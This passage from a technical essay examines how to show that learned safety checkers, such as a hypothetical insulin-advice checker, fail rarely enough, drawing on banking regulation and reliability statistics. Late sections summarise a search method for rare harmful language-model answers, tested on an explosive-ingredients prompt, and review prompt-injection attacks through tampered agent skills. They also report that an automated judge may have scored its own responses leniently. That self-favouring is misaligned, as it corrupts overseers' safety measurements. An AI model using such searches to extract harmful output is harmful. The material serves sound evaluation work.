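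For engineers, the two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. The supplier cannot reach the copy in use, but it does shape the next one, so an assurance case for the drone gun would need a separate argument for each. The army can keep the copy in use on its own hardware and regularly check that the file has not changed. It can also keep that copy running until a new version passes the same tests, although those tests might not reveal a change in behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The army cannot refuse new versions altogether, because the enemy will keep studying the old one.

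## What financial supervisors require of models used as controls

Banks have used statistical models as controls for decades. A fraud model scores each payment, and if the score reaches a threshold, the bank declines the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. A demand is a fraudulent payment, a miss is one the bank lets through, and a false block is a legitimate purchase it declines. A large bank's fraud controls may face 1,000 demands in a day, while an army with 50 drone guns might wait 40 years for 1,000 real demands on its safeguards. Systems that detect money laundering work more slowly. They flag unusual activity on an account, an investigator reviews the alert, and the bank reports anything suspicious to the authorities.

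Supervisors accept that fraud and money-laundering detection models make mistakes, and expect banks to find out how many. Missed fraud is fairly easy to count because customers complain when their money disappears. Banks get no such complaints from launderers, so missed laundering is harder to count.

### How banks validate these models

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise most American banking. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC on 17 April 2026, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

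Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. In a fraud model, they should check for missing outcomes. When a bank declines a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent, so if a new model is trained only on completed payments, its training data will contain few of the frauds that the old model caught. A bank can reduce this problem by letting through a small random share of high-scoring payments and recording what happens. The insulin service could not deliver dangerous advice as an experiment, but clinicians can judge the withheld messages instead.

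The agencies accept that theory may be of little use for judging some models. They suggest using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input influenced the output, or comparing them with other models. These alternatives are helpful for learned safeguards, whose decision rules nobody can read.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. A bank might train a fraud model on payments from January to June, run it on payments from July to September, and compare its scores with customers' fraud reports. Customers can take weeks to notice a theft, so the most recent payments will appear to include less fraud than they do.

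Money laundering needs a different method because nobody reports the misses. Banks take a sample of activity that scored just below the alert threshold and have investigators review it as if the system had flagged it. Suppose a bank gives each account a monthly score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70:

- 2,000 accounts score 70 or more, and investigators find 200 of them suspicious.
- 10,000 accounts score from 60 to 69. Investigators review a random 500 and find five suspicious, which suggests about 100 in the whole band.
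- 190,000 accounts score below 60.

Ignoring sampling error, the system missed at least 100 of 300 suspicious accounts, or a third. The true share could be much higher. If one in 1,000 of the lowest-scoring accounts were also suspicious, the system would have missed 290 of 490 suspicious accounts, or nearly 60%. Yet a random sample of 500 of the lowest-scoring accounts would have about a 60% chance of containing no suspicious ones. Sampling near the threshold therefore helps a bank decide whether to move it, but provides little information about the total number of misses.

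The insulin service could review delivered messages in the same way, as long as the checker's scores are spread out. If the scores were almost all zero or one, as they were for the guard described earlier, hardly any messages would fall just below the threshold, and clinicians would have to sample from everything the checker approved.

Both reviews rely on expert opinion. An investigator judges whether activity looks suspicious, often without ever learning whether it was laundering, and a clinician judges whether advice looks dangerous without seeing what happened to the patient. If the investigators and the model's developers share a mistaken idea of how launderers behave, the review will confirm it.

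The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies address shared blind spots through "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise the model throughout its life, from development to monitoring. These experts need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. In an assurance case, they would look for defeaters. The agencies judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so a bank need not create a separate department. That is sensible for small teams, although a reviewer whose bonus depends on the product's launch date may struggle to stay objective.

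Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the model. The agencies recommend assessing models together as well as separately, because shared data or assumptions can make several fail at once.

Banks often buy these models and may not receive the code or the training data. The agencies still expect banks to learn what they can about a model's design and development data, and to monitor its results themselves. A bank can check a fraud model by comparing the supplier's scores with thousands of its own confirmed frauds. The company behind the insulin checker has no comparable record when it starts.

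### An EU rule with a maximum fraud rate

American guidance on models sets no maximum error rate, but an EU payment rule does. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A payment provider may skip this step for a payment that its risk analysis finds to be low-risk, provided that the payment is small enough and the provider's fraud rate is low enough:

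| Largest payment exempt | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This exemption is not available above €500. The provider calculates the rate each quarter, separately for cards and transfers:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent online payments ÷ value of all online payments

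Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of online card payments in a quarter, of which €500,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, below the 0.06% limit, so it may skip authentication for low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000, the rate is 0.07%, and the provider must immediately tell its supervisor how it plans to bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It can start again after one quarter at or below the limit.

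The rule also requires the provider to combine the risk factors for each payment into a score. The provider cannot use the exemption if its analysis finds, for example, signs of malware, a known fraud pattern or an abnormal location. Auditors must review the method, the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

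The rule does not exclude learned models or require a provider to explain each of a model's verdicts to the supervisor. But it measures the fraud that remains after all the controls have acted, which depends on how much fraud is attempted as well as on how well the controls work. The hazard rate similarly depends on both the demand rate and the PFD, and is the product of the two. If attempted fraud makes up 0.5% of payment value and the controls miss a tenth of it, the fraud rate is about 0.05%. If attempts rise to 2% and the controls still miss a tenth, the rate is about 0.2%, which is too high for any exemption.

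A provider with a poor risk model can also have a low overall fraud rate, because the rate covers both authenticated and exempt payments. Suppose €900 million of the provider's payments were authenticated, with 0.01% fraud, and €100 million were exempt, with 0.4% fraud. The overall rate is 0.049%, which qualifies for the €250 limit, even though fraud is 40 times as common among exempt payments as among authenticated ones. An assurance case for the risk model should therefore report the fraud rate for exempt payments separately.

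The EU is replacing the directive behind these rates. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and new technical standards are due to follow. The 2018 rates appear to apply until then, but a provider should check for changes before relying on them.

### Why the same bargain would not work for insulin

The EU can tolerate a known rate of fraud because the losses are frequent, small and can mostly be refunded. A €500 limit on exempt payments stops any one of them from dominating total losses. Banks must generally refund unauthorised payments promptly, and a payer whose bank did not require strong authentication normally bears none of the loss. If the risk model deteriorates, the industry loses some money over two bad quarters before the exemption ends.

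None of this is true of the insulin checker. A miss could kill a patient, and a refund can't reverse that. In the service described earlier, the assistant drafts about 90 unsafe messages a quarter. If the company claims a PFD of 0.004 but the true figure is 0.02, the checker still has about a one in six chance of getting through a quarter without a miss. So even if clinicians noticed every miss, the company could see a perfect record from a checker five times worse than it claimed.

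A catastrophe that might happen once in a century is harder still, because a regulator cannot wait for several to happen before withdrawing permission. The EU's approach could work for minor, reversible errors in the insulin service, such as a false block that delays a reminder to order more needles, but misses that could kill someone still require evidence collected beforehand.

### The April 2026 guidance and its exclusions

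American supervisors published detailed expectations for models in 2011, in guidance widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same guidance and also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Money-laundering models no longer have a separate statement, but the general principles still apply to them.

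The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

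If a bank ran the insulin service, the guidance would cover neither the maximum-dose rule, which is too simple, nor the language model that checks advice, which is generative. The guidance can also cover one fraud control but not another that does the same job. It covers a conventional classifier that scores payments, but probably not a language model that reads the message attached to a payment and gives it a fraud score. It is less clear whether it covers classifiers built on language models, like those of Kezins and colleagues, because they produce only a score.

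The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still tell banks to use their existing risk management to guide the controls for excluded systems. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its generative models.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The word "alone" is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, under which supervisors can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, supervisors would not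 criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance and never testing its fraud filter, but they could act if the untested filter made the bank's business unsafe.

In April, the agencies also promised to ask for public comments "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have done so. The executive summary of the OCC's next major document on the subject, from November, cites the April guidance but does not mention a request for comments.

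### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

That document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, which the agency published on 4 November. The name is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that American law calls artificial intelligence, together with their potential. The term therefore covers a bank's customer service chatbot. The framework is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

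It has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance group concerns evidence that controls continue to work, and includes testing, documentation, oversight of suppliers, and internal audit with independent challenge. A bank could use the components as headings for an assurance case, but would have to supply the claim and argument itself.

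*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the OCC regards some established model risk principles as instructive. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to the consequences of a failure, the rate at which the system changes, its non-determinism and its reliance on outside suppliers. The rigour and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Covering rare events is important for a safeguard because a payment filter with excellent average performance could still miss every fraud in which a criminal persuades a pensioner to transfer their life savings.

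In the framework's illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers, the OCC suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives them and how closely people oversee them, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better basis than the one in the April guidance, where a control's status can depend on whether it uses a generative model.

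A person can oversee a system by approving each action before it happens, or by monitoring it with the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank that scores thousands of payments a minute must rely on monitoring for most of them, and must show that the person doing it could notice a failure in time to intervene.

Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements, as Morrison Foerster notes, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do. The OCC expects to update it regularly. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

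### Britain's broader definition of a model

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets firmer expectations in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to identify and classify their models, govern them, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently and limit the damage when a model performs badly. A named senior manager must be responsible for the overall framework.

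The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that returns "block" or "allow" fits it more easily than it fits the American definition. The PRA's statement does not exclude generative AI. The PRA suggests that banks consider how far people can interpret and explain a model when they assess its complexity.

A learned fraud filter could satisfy the PRA's SS1/23. The PRA sets no maximum miss rate, and a bank can respond to a weakness by restricting what the model does, for instance by having a person review large transfers. Compliance would be harder with a rented language model, because the PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that suppliers' models have been validated to the banks' own standards. Banks must also check a model's performance against their own outcomes, which a bank can do if it has plenty of confirmed frauds.

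### Hard limits on trading orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission sets a stricter requirement for stockbrokers. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. Before orders reach the market, the broker's controls must stop any that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, and must reject erroneous ones by checking price, size and duplication. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

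Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 shows why checking afterwards is not enough. Faulty software at the American trading firm sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The regulator later fined it $12 million for breaking the rule. A quarterly average would have been useless, because a single event caused the loss and threatened to destroy the firm.

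The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not perfect, and it does not explicitly forbid statistical methods. But a broker would struggle to defend a learned filter as its only check on order size. If the limit is 10,000 shares, one line of ordinary code can reject every larger order, while a learned filter might occasionally let one through. The filter would be more useful for catching orders that are within the limits but look wrong for a particular customer, such as a pension fund's orders to buy and sell the same share every few seconds when it has not traded that way before. False blocks also matter, because a rejected order might have protected the customer from a falling price.

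The broker must also keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. It can use third-party software, but a language model that a supplier hosts and can replace overnight would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. A fixed copy on the broker's own computers would be safer.

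## How many tests support a claimed failure rate

If a miss could kill a patient, the company has to measure the insulin checker's miss rate before anyone uses the service. Suppose clinicians prepare 1,000 drafts that a patient could not safely follow, and the checker blocks all of them. A checker that misses one such draft in 500 would still block all 1,000 about one time in seven. The company needs enough tests to make such a lucky result improbable.

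### When the checker misses nothing

Let p be the highest PFD the company can accept, n the number of test demands, and C the confidence it wants, such as 0.99. Assume that the demands are independent draws from the operational profile and that the checker does not change during the test.

1. A checker whose PFD is exactly p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse checker has a smaller chance.
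2. The company wants a checker that bad to pass all n tests with a probability of at most 1 − C, so it needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and C = 0.99, the right-hand side is 4,602.9, so the company needs 4,603 tests without a miss. The same calculation for the top of each SIL band gives:

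| PFD to show | Band | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| below 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| below 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Supporting a failure probability of p takes roughly 3/p tests without a failure for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. Each higher SIL band requires ten times as many tests, while going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more. For the PFD of 0.004 in the earlier examples, 99% confidence would take 1,149 tests. Passing these tests supports only the numerical part of a SIL.

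In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that 95% confidence means software with a PFD worse than claimed has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that a checker that passed has a 95% chance of being good. For example, if a company builds only bad checkers, about one in twenty may still pass, and all of those will be bad.

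### What one miss costs

The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends the calculation to tests with misses. After x misses in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer misses is exactly 1 − C. With no misses this is the formula above. With one miss, p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − C

If the insulin checker misses one of its 4,603 drafts, the 99% bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.0014. A test that allows one miss and still supports 0.001 needs 6,636 drafts, and one that allows two needs about 8,400.

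A large test can support a claimed failure rate even if the system fails many times. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car's stop-sign detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss fewer than 2 signs in 1,000. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the detector must miss fewer than 149, or about 0.15%. This limit is below 0.2% because the detector could, by chance, miss fewer signs in the test than its true failure rate would predict.

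The company has to set the number of tests and the number of misses allowed before testing starts. Suppose it plans 4,603 tests with no misses allowed, sees one miss, and then decides to continue to 6,636 tests with one miss allowed. A checker with a PFD of 0.001 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 1% to 1.6%.

Fixing the fault has a similar effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that engineers who find a failure in reactor protection software usually repair the software and start again with a new sequence of demands. A retrained checker is a new checker, so its testing also restarts from zero on fresh drafts. Even then, if the company tests ten versions that all have a PFD of 0.001, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one passes a 99% test.

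Some researchers report two-sided intervals, which split the permitted error equally between the two ends. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a one-sided 97.5% bound.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that some critical systems need, because the length of the test grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate being claimed. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years on one test rig, or 525 years on a thousand rigs running in parallel.

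The limit is less severe for a checker because a computer can run 46,050 drafts through it quickly, but preparing the drafts takes much longer. If a clinician needs five minutes to write and confirm each one, 4,603 drafts take about ten working weeks and 46,050 take more than two years. If a service produced one unsafe draft a day and the company wanted at most one dangerous message per century to reach a patient, the PFD would have to be below 1 in 36,500. Demonstrating that would take about 168,000 drafts and 14,000 hours of clinicians' time. A language model could write drafts faster, but it might leave out the same dangers that the checker fails to recognise.

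Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a software-based primary protection system and a hardwired secondary one. Salako and Zhao report that the target PFD was 0.001 for the software and 0.0001 for the hardwired system. They say the stricter target needs between 10,000 and 100,000 tests for 99% confidence, which is consistent with the 46,050 in the table. The software target would need 4,603.

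Independence is a reasonable assumption for a protection system if demands are rare and the software and plant return to the same state between them. The assumption fits the insulin checker less well, because the checker reads the whole conversation and an early misunderstanding can affect several verdicts. Sizewell is still a useful model for dividing targets. Engineers there set the more modest target for the system that was harder to analyse. The insulin company could likewise claim a failure rate of 0.001 for its learned checker and a much lower rate for the maximum-dose rule.

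Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that black-box testing of a learned system will typically not be enough to show that it meets its safety target. A measured failure rate is only a proxy for the real one, because failures concentrate in certain kinds of input and nobody knows exactly how often those inputs arise. Burton recommends adding evidence about what errors the model makes and why. This evidence would help clinicians decide which drafts to write, but it does not by itself reduce the number of tests needed from 4,603.

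### Counting evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can give earlier evidence a numerical weight. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each range of possible PFDs, and updates it with the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that might justify a prior, such as successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process.

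Few assessors can defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they commit to only one or two statements and then use the least favourable prior that is consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the insulin checker's PFD is at most 0.0001, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 0.001. (The numbers adapt an example from Salako and Zhao, whose targets are ten times stricter.)

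1. The assessor gives a probability of 0.75 to PFDs of 0.0001 or less, and 0.25 to everything higher.
2. The assessor arranges these probabilities as unfavourably as possible. The whole 0.75 goes at exactly 0.0001, because within that range a checker with this PFD is the least likely to pass. The whole 0.25 goes just above 0.001, because among unacceptable checkers one with this PFD is the most likely to pass.
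3. The checker passes n tests without a miss. The weight of the good possibility becomes 0.75 × 0.9999ⁿ, and that of the bad one becomes 0.25 × 0.999ⁿ.
4. The assessor's confidence is the good weight divided by the sum of the two.

After 2,050 tests, the weights are 0.611 and 0.032, and the confidence is 95%. The plain formula required 2,995 tests, so the earlier evidence has saved almost a third of them. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

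| Starting confidence in a PFD of at most 0.0001 | Tests without a miss for 95% confidence in at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Below about 56%, the Bayesian assessor needs more tests than the plain formula requires. That formula doesn't account for how likely the checker was to be bad before testing.

One objection is that nobody believes the prior in step 2, which allows the PFD to be only 0.0001 or just over 0.001. Salako and Muhammad accept this, but answer that the assessor's real beliefs are the statements in step 1 and that the prior is only a cautious way of interpreting them. They also warn that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The least favourable prior for "the PFD is at most 0.001" differs from the one for "the checker will handle the next 100 demands".

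The 75% starting confidence is much harder to defend. Salako and Zhao call obtaining priors from experts an open problem, and it is especially difficult for a learned safeguard. The guard models described earlier missed between 6% and 50% of what they should have caught, so an assessor would need remarkable evidence to be 75% confident that a new one misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. A starting confidence of 10% would be generous, and at 10% the company needs nearly twice as many tests with this method as with the plain formula.

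An assessor could raise the starting confidence if a previous version had passed a large test and there was good evidence that the new version was no worse. Salako and Zhao cite several studies of such "improvement arguments". These arguments are difficult to make for a learned checker because, as Morikawa and Matsubara pointed out, engineers cannot tell which behaviours retraining has changed.

A single miss also weakens this argument more than it weakens the plain bound. After a miss, the least favourable arrangement puts the 0.75 probability at a PFD of zero. The miss rules that value out, so no confidence in the checker remains. To avoid this, the assessor must also commit to a lowest credible PFD. If that is one in a million, the assessor in the example needs about 8,760 tests with one miss, compared with 4,742 under the Clopper-Pearson bound at the same 95% confidence.

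### When one result predicts the next

All these figures rest on independence, and the two papers by Salako and Zhao examine what happens when an assessor doubts it. They use a model with two numbers: x, the PFD, and λ, the probability that a miss on one test is followed by a miss on the next. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, misses come in runs, and so do successes. The probability of n tests without a miss is

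(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A checker with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 has a 1% chance of passing 459 tests if the tests are independent. That chance rises to 62% if λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next, is 0.9. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the checker has a 99% chance of passing any number of tests.

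Now suppose the assessor who starts with 75% confidence also sees a 5% chance that the tests are completely dependent in this way and the checker's failure rate is just above 0.001. Confidence peaks at about 90% after 3,600 tests, never reaching 95%, then falls to 85% after 10,000 tests and 43% after 30,000.

The fall occurs because a growing run of passes gradually becomes evidence that the tests all amount to one easy question. A perfect record would then be no surprise, whereas even a checker with a PFD of 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests. Salako and Zhao prove that in their model this eventually happens whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive dependence and has a continuous prior for the PFD. They suggest two causes to look for: unrepresentatively easy test demands, and a fault in whatever decides whether a response was correct.

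The outcome is different for a system that might contain no faults. An assessor who is 70% confident that simple reactor protection software is perfect will see confidence rise and then level off as the software passes tests, because a perfect program could pass any number of them. Salako and Zhao argue that driving software built on imperfect machine learning cannot be expected to be fault-free. The same applies to the insulin checker, a language model that judges medical advice, so its assessor cannot rely on this result.

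They also find that a few scattered failures can sometimes justify more confidence in a system than none would, because isolated failures show that the tests do not all repeat one result. The company can get some of this reassurance without waiting for its checker to miss something, by running a deliberately weakened version, perhaps with half its policy deleted, on the same drafts. If the weakened checker also gets a perfect score, the drafts are too easy or the scoring is broken.

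### Ten wordings of one danger

The easiest way to reach 4,603 drafts is to write 460 and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the checker treats all ten wordings alike, the company has run only 460 tests, and the 99% bound on the failure rate is 0.01 instead of 0.001. If the checker treats them partly alike, the bound is between 0.001 and 0.01.

Survey statisticians have a rule for this situation. With m wordings of each case and a correlation of ρ between the results for any two wordings, n tests are worth about

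n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the company's 4,600 drafts are worth about 840, and the bound is roughly 0.0055. Unfortunately, a test without misses provides no way of estimating ρ. The cautious choice is to count each case once, however many wordings it has.

Rewording cases still helps find faults. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which is meant to provoke as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often a random input causes a failure. The insulin company could use its ten wordings for debugging. For assessment, it should draw cases at random from the operational profile and use one wording of each. Whether that profile matches real demands is a separate question.

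### A grader that misses failures

When clinicians write every dangerous draft, scoring is simple because any draft the checker allows is a miss. If the company samples real conversations instead, it needs a grader to decide which delivered messages were dangerous. For thousands of conversations, the grader will probably be another language model, and it will make mistakes too.

Suppose the grader recognises 80% of dangerous messages and finds none in 4,603 sampled conversations. The 99% bound of 0.001 applies only to failures the grader can recognise. The bound on all failures is 0.001 ÷ 0.8, or 0.00125. To bring that down to 0.001, the company would have to sample 5,755 conversations and again find none. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) describe the same correction in *False Floors*. A grader that misses a fraction β of harms makes the measured rate too low by a factor of about 1/(1 − β). They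 had not measured β for the automated judge in their experiments, and they warn that this error affects results of zero the most.

The 80% is also an estimate. A grader that recognised 40 of 50 known dangerous messages might recognise only 70% of all dangerous messages, which would raise the bound to about 0.0014. The correction fails if the grader makes the same mistakes as the checker, because it will never count those misses, however many conversations the company samples.

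Bhatti and Vaddina found that an automated judge may have favored itself when scoring a published set of attacks on AI agents. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the five models attacked. It recorded a success rate of 26% for attacks on itself and 57.5% for attacks on the other four. It may be the hardest of the five to attack, but these data cannot rule out that it scored its own responses more leniently. In a separate set, two published judges agreed on 83% of the same chat answers, and changing the judge changed which model appeared safest.

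### Many runs of one prompt

Running the checker 4,603 times on one dangerous draft estimates m(x), the chance that it misses that draft. The PFD is the average of m(x) over all the demands that might arise. If the checker never misses in 4,603 runs on a draft with advice about a skipped meal, the company can be 99% confident that m(x) is below 0.001 for that draft, but it has learned nothing about how the checker handles drafts about pump failures. Running the checker once on each of 4,603 randomly drawn drafts bounds the PFD, even if the checker samples its output, because each trial draws both a random demand and a random run.

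Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study how likely a model is to answer one fixed prompt harmfully. Repeated sampling gives a Clopper-Pearson interval for this probability, but its lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, which may take millions of samples. They therefore developed a search for rare harmful answers.

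All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model computes a probability for every branch, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of that answer. The search has four steps:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted language model.
2. Average the tested model's internal numbers over each group. The difference between the averages points in a "harmful direction".
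3. Score each partial answer by its probability and by how closely its internal numbers align with that direction. Extend the highest-scoring one with its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
4. Check each new partial answer with a classifier or a list of banned words. If it is harmful, add its probability to a running total and leave that branch, because nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the harm.

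The running total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because it sums the exact probabilities of distinct harmful answers. If the harmful direction guides the search poorly, the search finds fewer of these answers, but the total is still a lower bound.

Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers at any temperature, and the 95% intervals for the rate of harmful answers ran from zero to about 0.04 or 0.05. The search proved lower bounds on that rate of up to 6 in 10 million. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen complete answers, so the intervals reached roughly 0.26. The best lower bound for Phi-4 was 3 in 100 trillion.

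These results are much more useful for refuting a safety claim than for supporting one, because a safety case needs an upper bound on the failure rate, and the upper bounds here are ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds. At a temperature of 0.8, the probability that Llama names one of the chemicals is between 6 in 10 million and 5 in 100, a factor of about 80,000. If a developer claimed a probability below 1 in 10 million, the search would refute the claim and provide the answers that disprove it. So far the method can only show that a model should not be certified, although Nazeri and colleagues present it as a route to certification.

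The word list also limits what the proof means, because the list counts as harmful any refusal that names one of the chemicals but misses a recipe that uses a trade name.

If an insulin checker's first word is its verdict, the operator can read m(x) from the probability of that word and does not need a search. The search could help with a checker that reasons in writing first, by finding improbable lines of reasoning that end in "safe". But it needs the model's token probabilities and internal numbers, which a company renting a model may not get. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the search from single prompts to distributions of prompts to future work.

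### Zero successes in 130 attacks

A perfect record is also weaker evidence if some of the tests could not have produced a failure. Bhatti and Vaddina re-examined published experiments in which an AI agent loads a "skill" (a file of instructions) that an attacker has tampered with. The experimenters had tried four protections: asking the user to confirm, denying network access, auditing code before running it, and taking a second look at the plan. Each had a perfect record, with no successful attacks in 130 episodes.

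Crediting a protection with stopping an attack requires knowing that the attack would have worked without it. Of the 130 episodes, 30 had no comparable run without the protection, and for another 30, the comparable unprotected attacks had all failed. The remaining 70 still differed from their comparison runs in the number of turns the agent took. Unprotected attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent worked over several turns but only 23% of the time in a single turn, and most of the protected runs were not multi-turn. Matching on the number of turns as well left 10 episodes.

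| Episodes that count | Number | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes with the protection on | 130 | 0.028 |
| Those whose comparison runs included successful attacks | 70 | 0.051 |
| Those also matched on how the agent ran | 10 | 0.308 |

The absence of successful attacks therefore supports a claim that fewer than 3% of attacks succeed, or that fewer than 31% do, depending on which episodes are counted. The 3% figure assumes that the 130 episodes were independent, but many were reruns of the same few attacks. All four protections also faced the same 130 episodes, so their perfect records don't count as four separate tests.

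An attack counts as a demand on a safeguard only if it would have succeeded without the safeguard. The insulin company could likewise overcount demands by including drafts that only look dangerous. A message telling a patient to double a dose is harmless if the prescription allows it, so blocking it is a false block. If clinicians later decide that 1,000 of the 4,603 test drafts were safe to follow, the checker has faced only 3,603 demands, and the 99% bound is 0.0013.

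## When test results stop applying in use

A clean record on 4,603 test drafts is evidence about real patients only if the checker in service is the same model that clinicians tested and receives the same kinds of dangerous draft in the same proportions. Every measured failure rate depends on this premise, which can fail in three ways: patients and their treatments change, somebody may search for messages that get past the checker, and the company or its supplier will eventually replace the model.

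### When the mix of demands changes

The operational profile covers every input in real use, but the PFD depends only on the demands, so a rush of harmless questions about needles leaves it unchanged. Suppose the insulin checker handles advice about injection pens well and advice about pumps badly, and over a year many patients switch to pumps:

| Kind of demand | Miss rate | Share of demands in testing | Share a year later |
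|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 0.002 | 96% | 60% |
| Pumps | 0.05 | 4% | 40% |

Weighted by these shares, the PFD in testing was 0.96 × 0.002 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 0.004. A year later it is 0.6 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.021. The checker's failure rate for each kind of advice hasn't changed, but with one unsafe draft a day, it now misses one about every 47 days instead of every 255.

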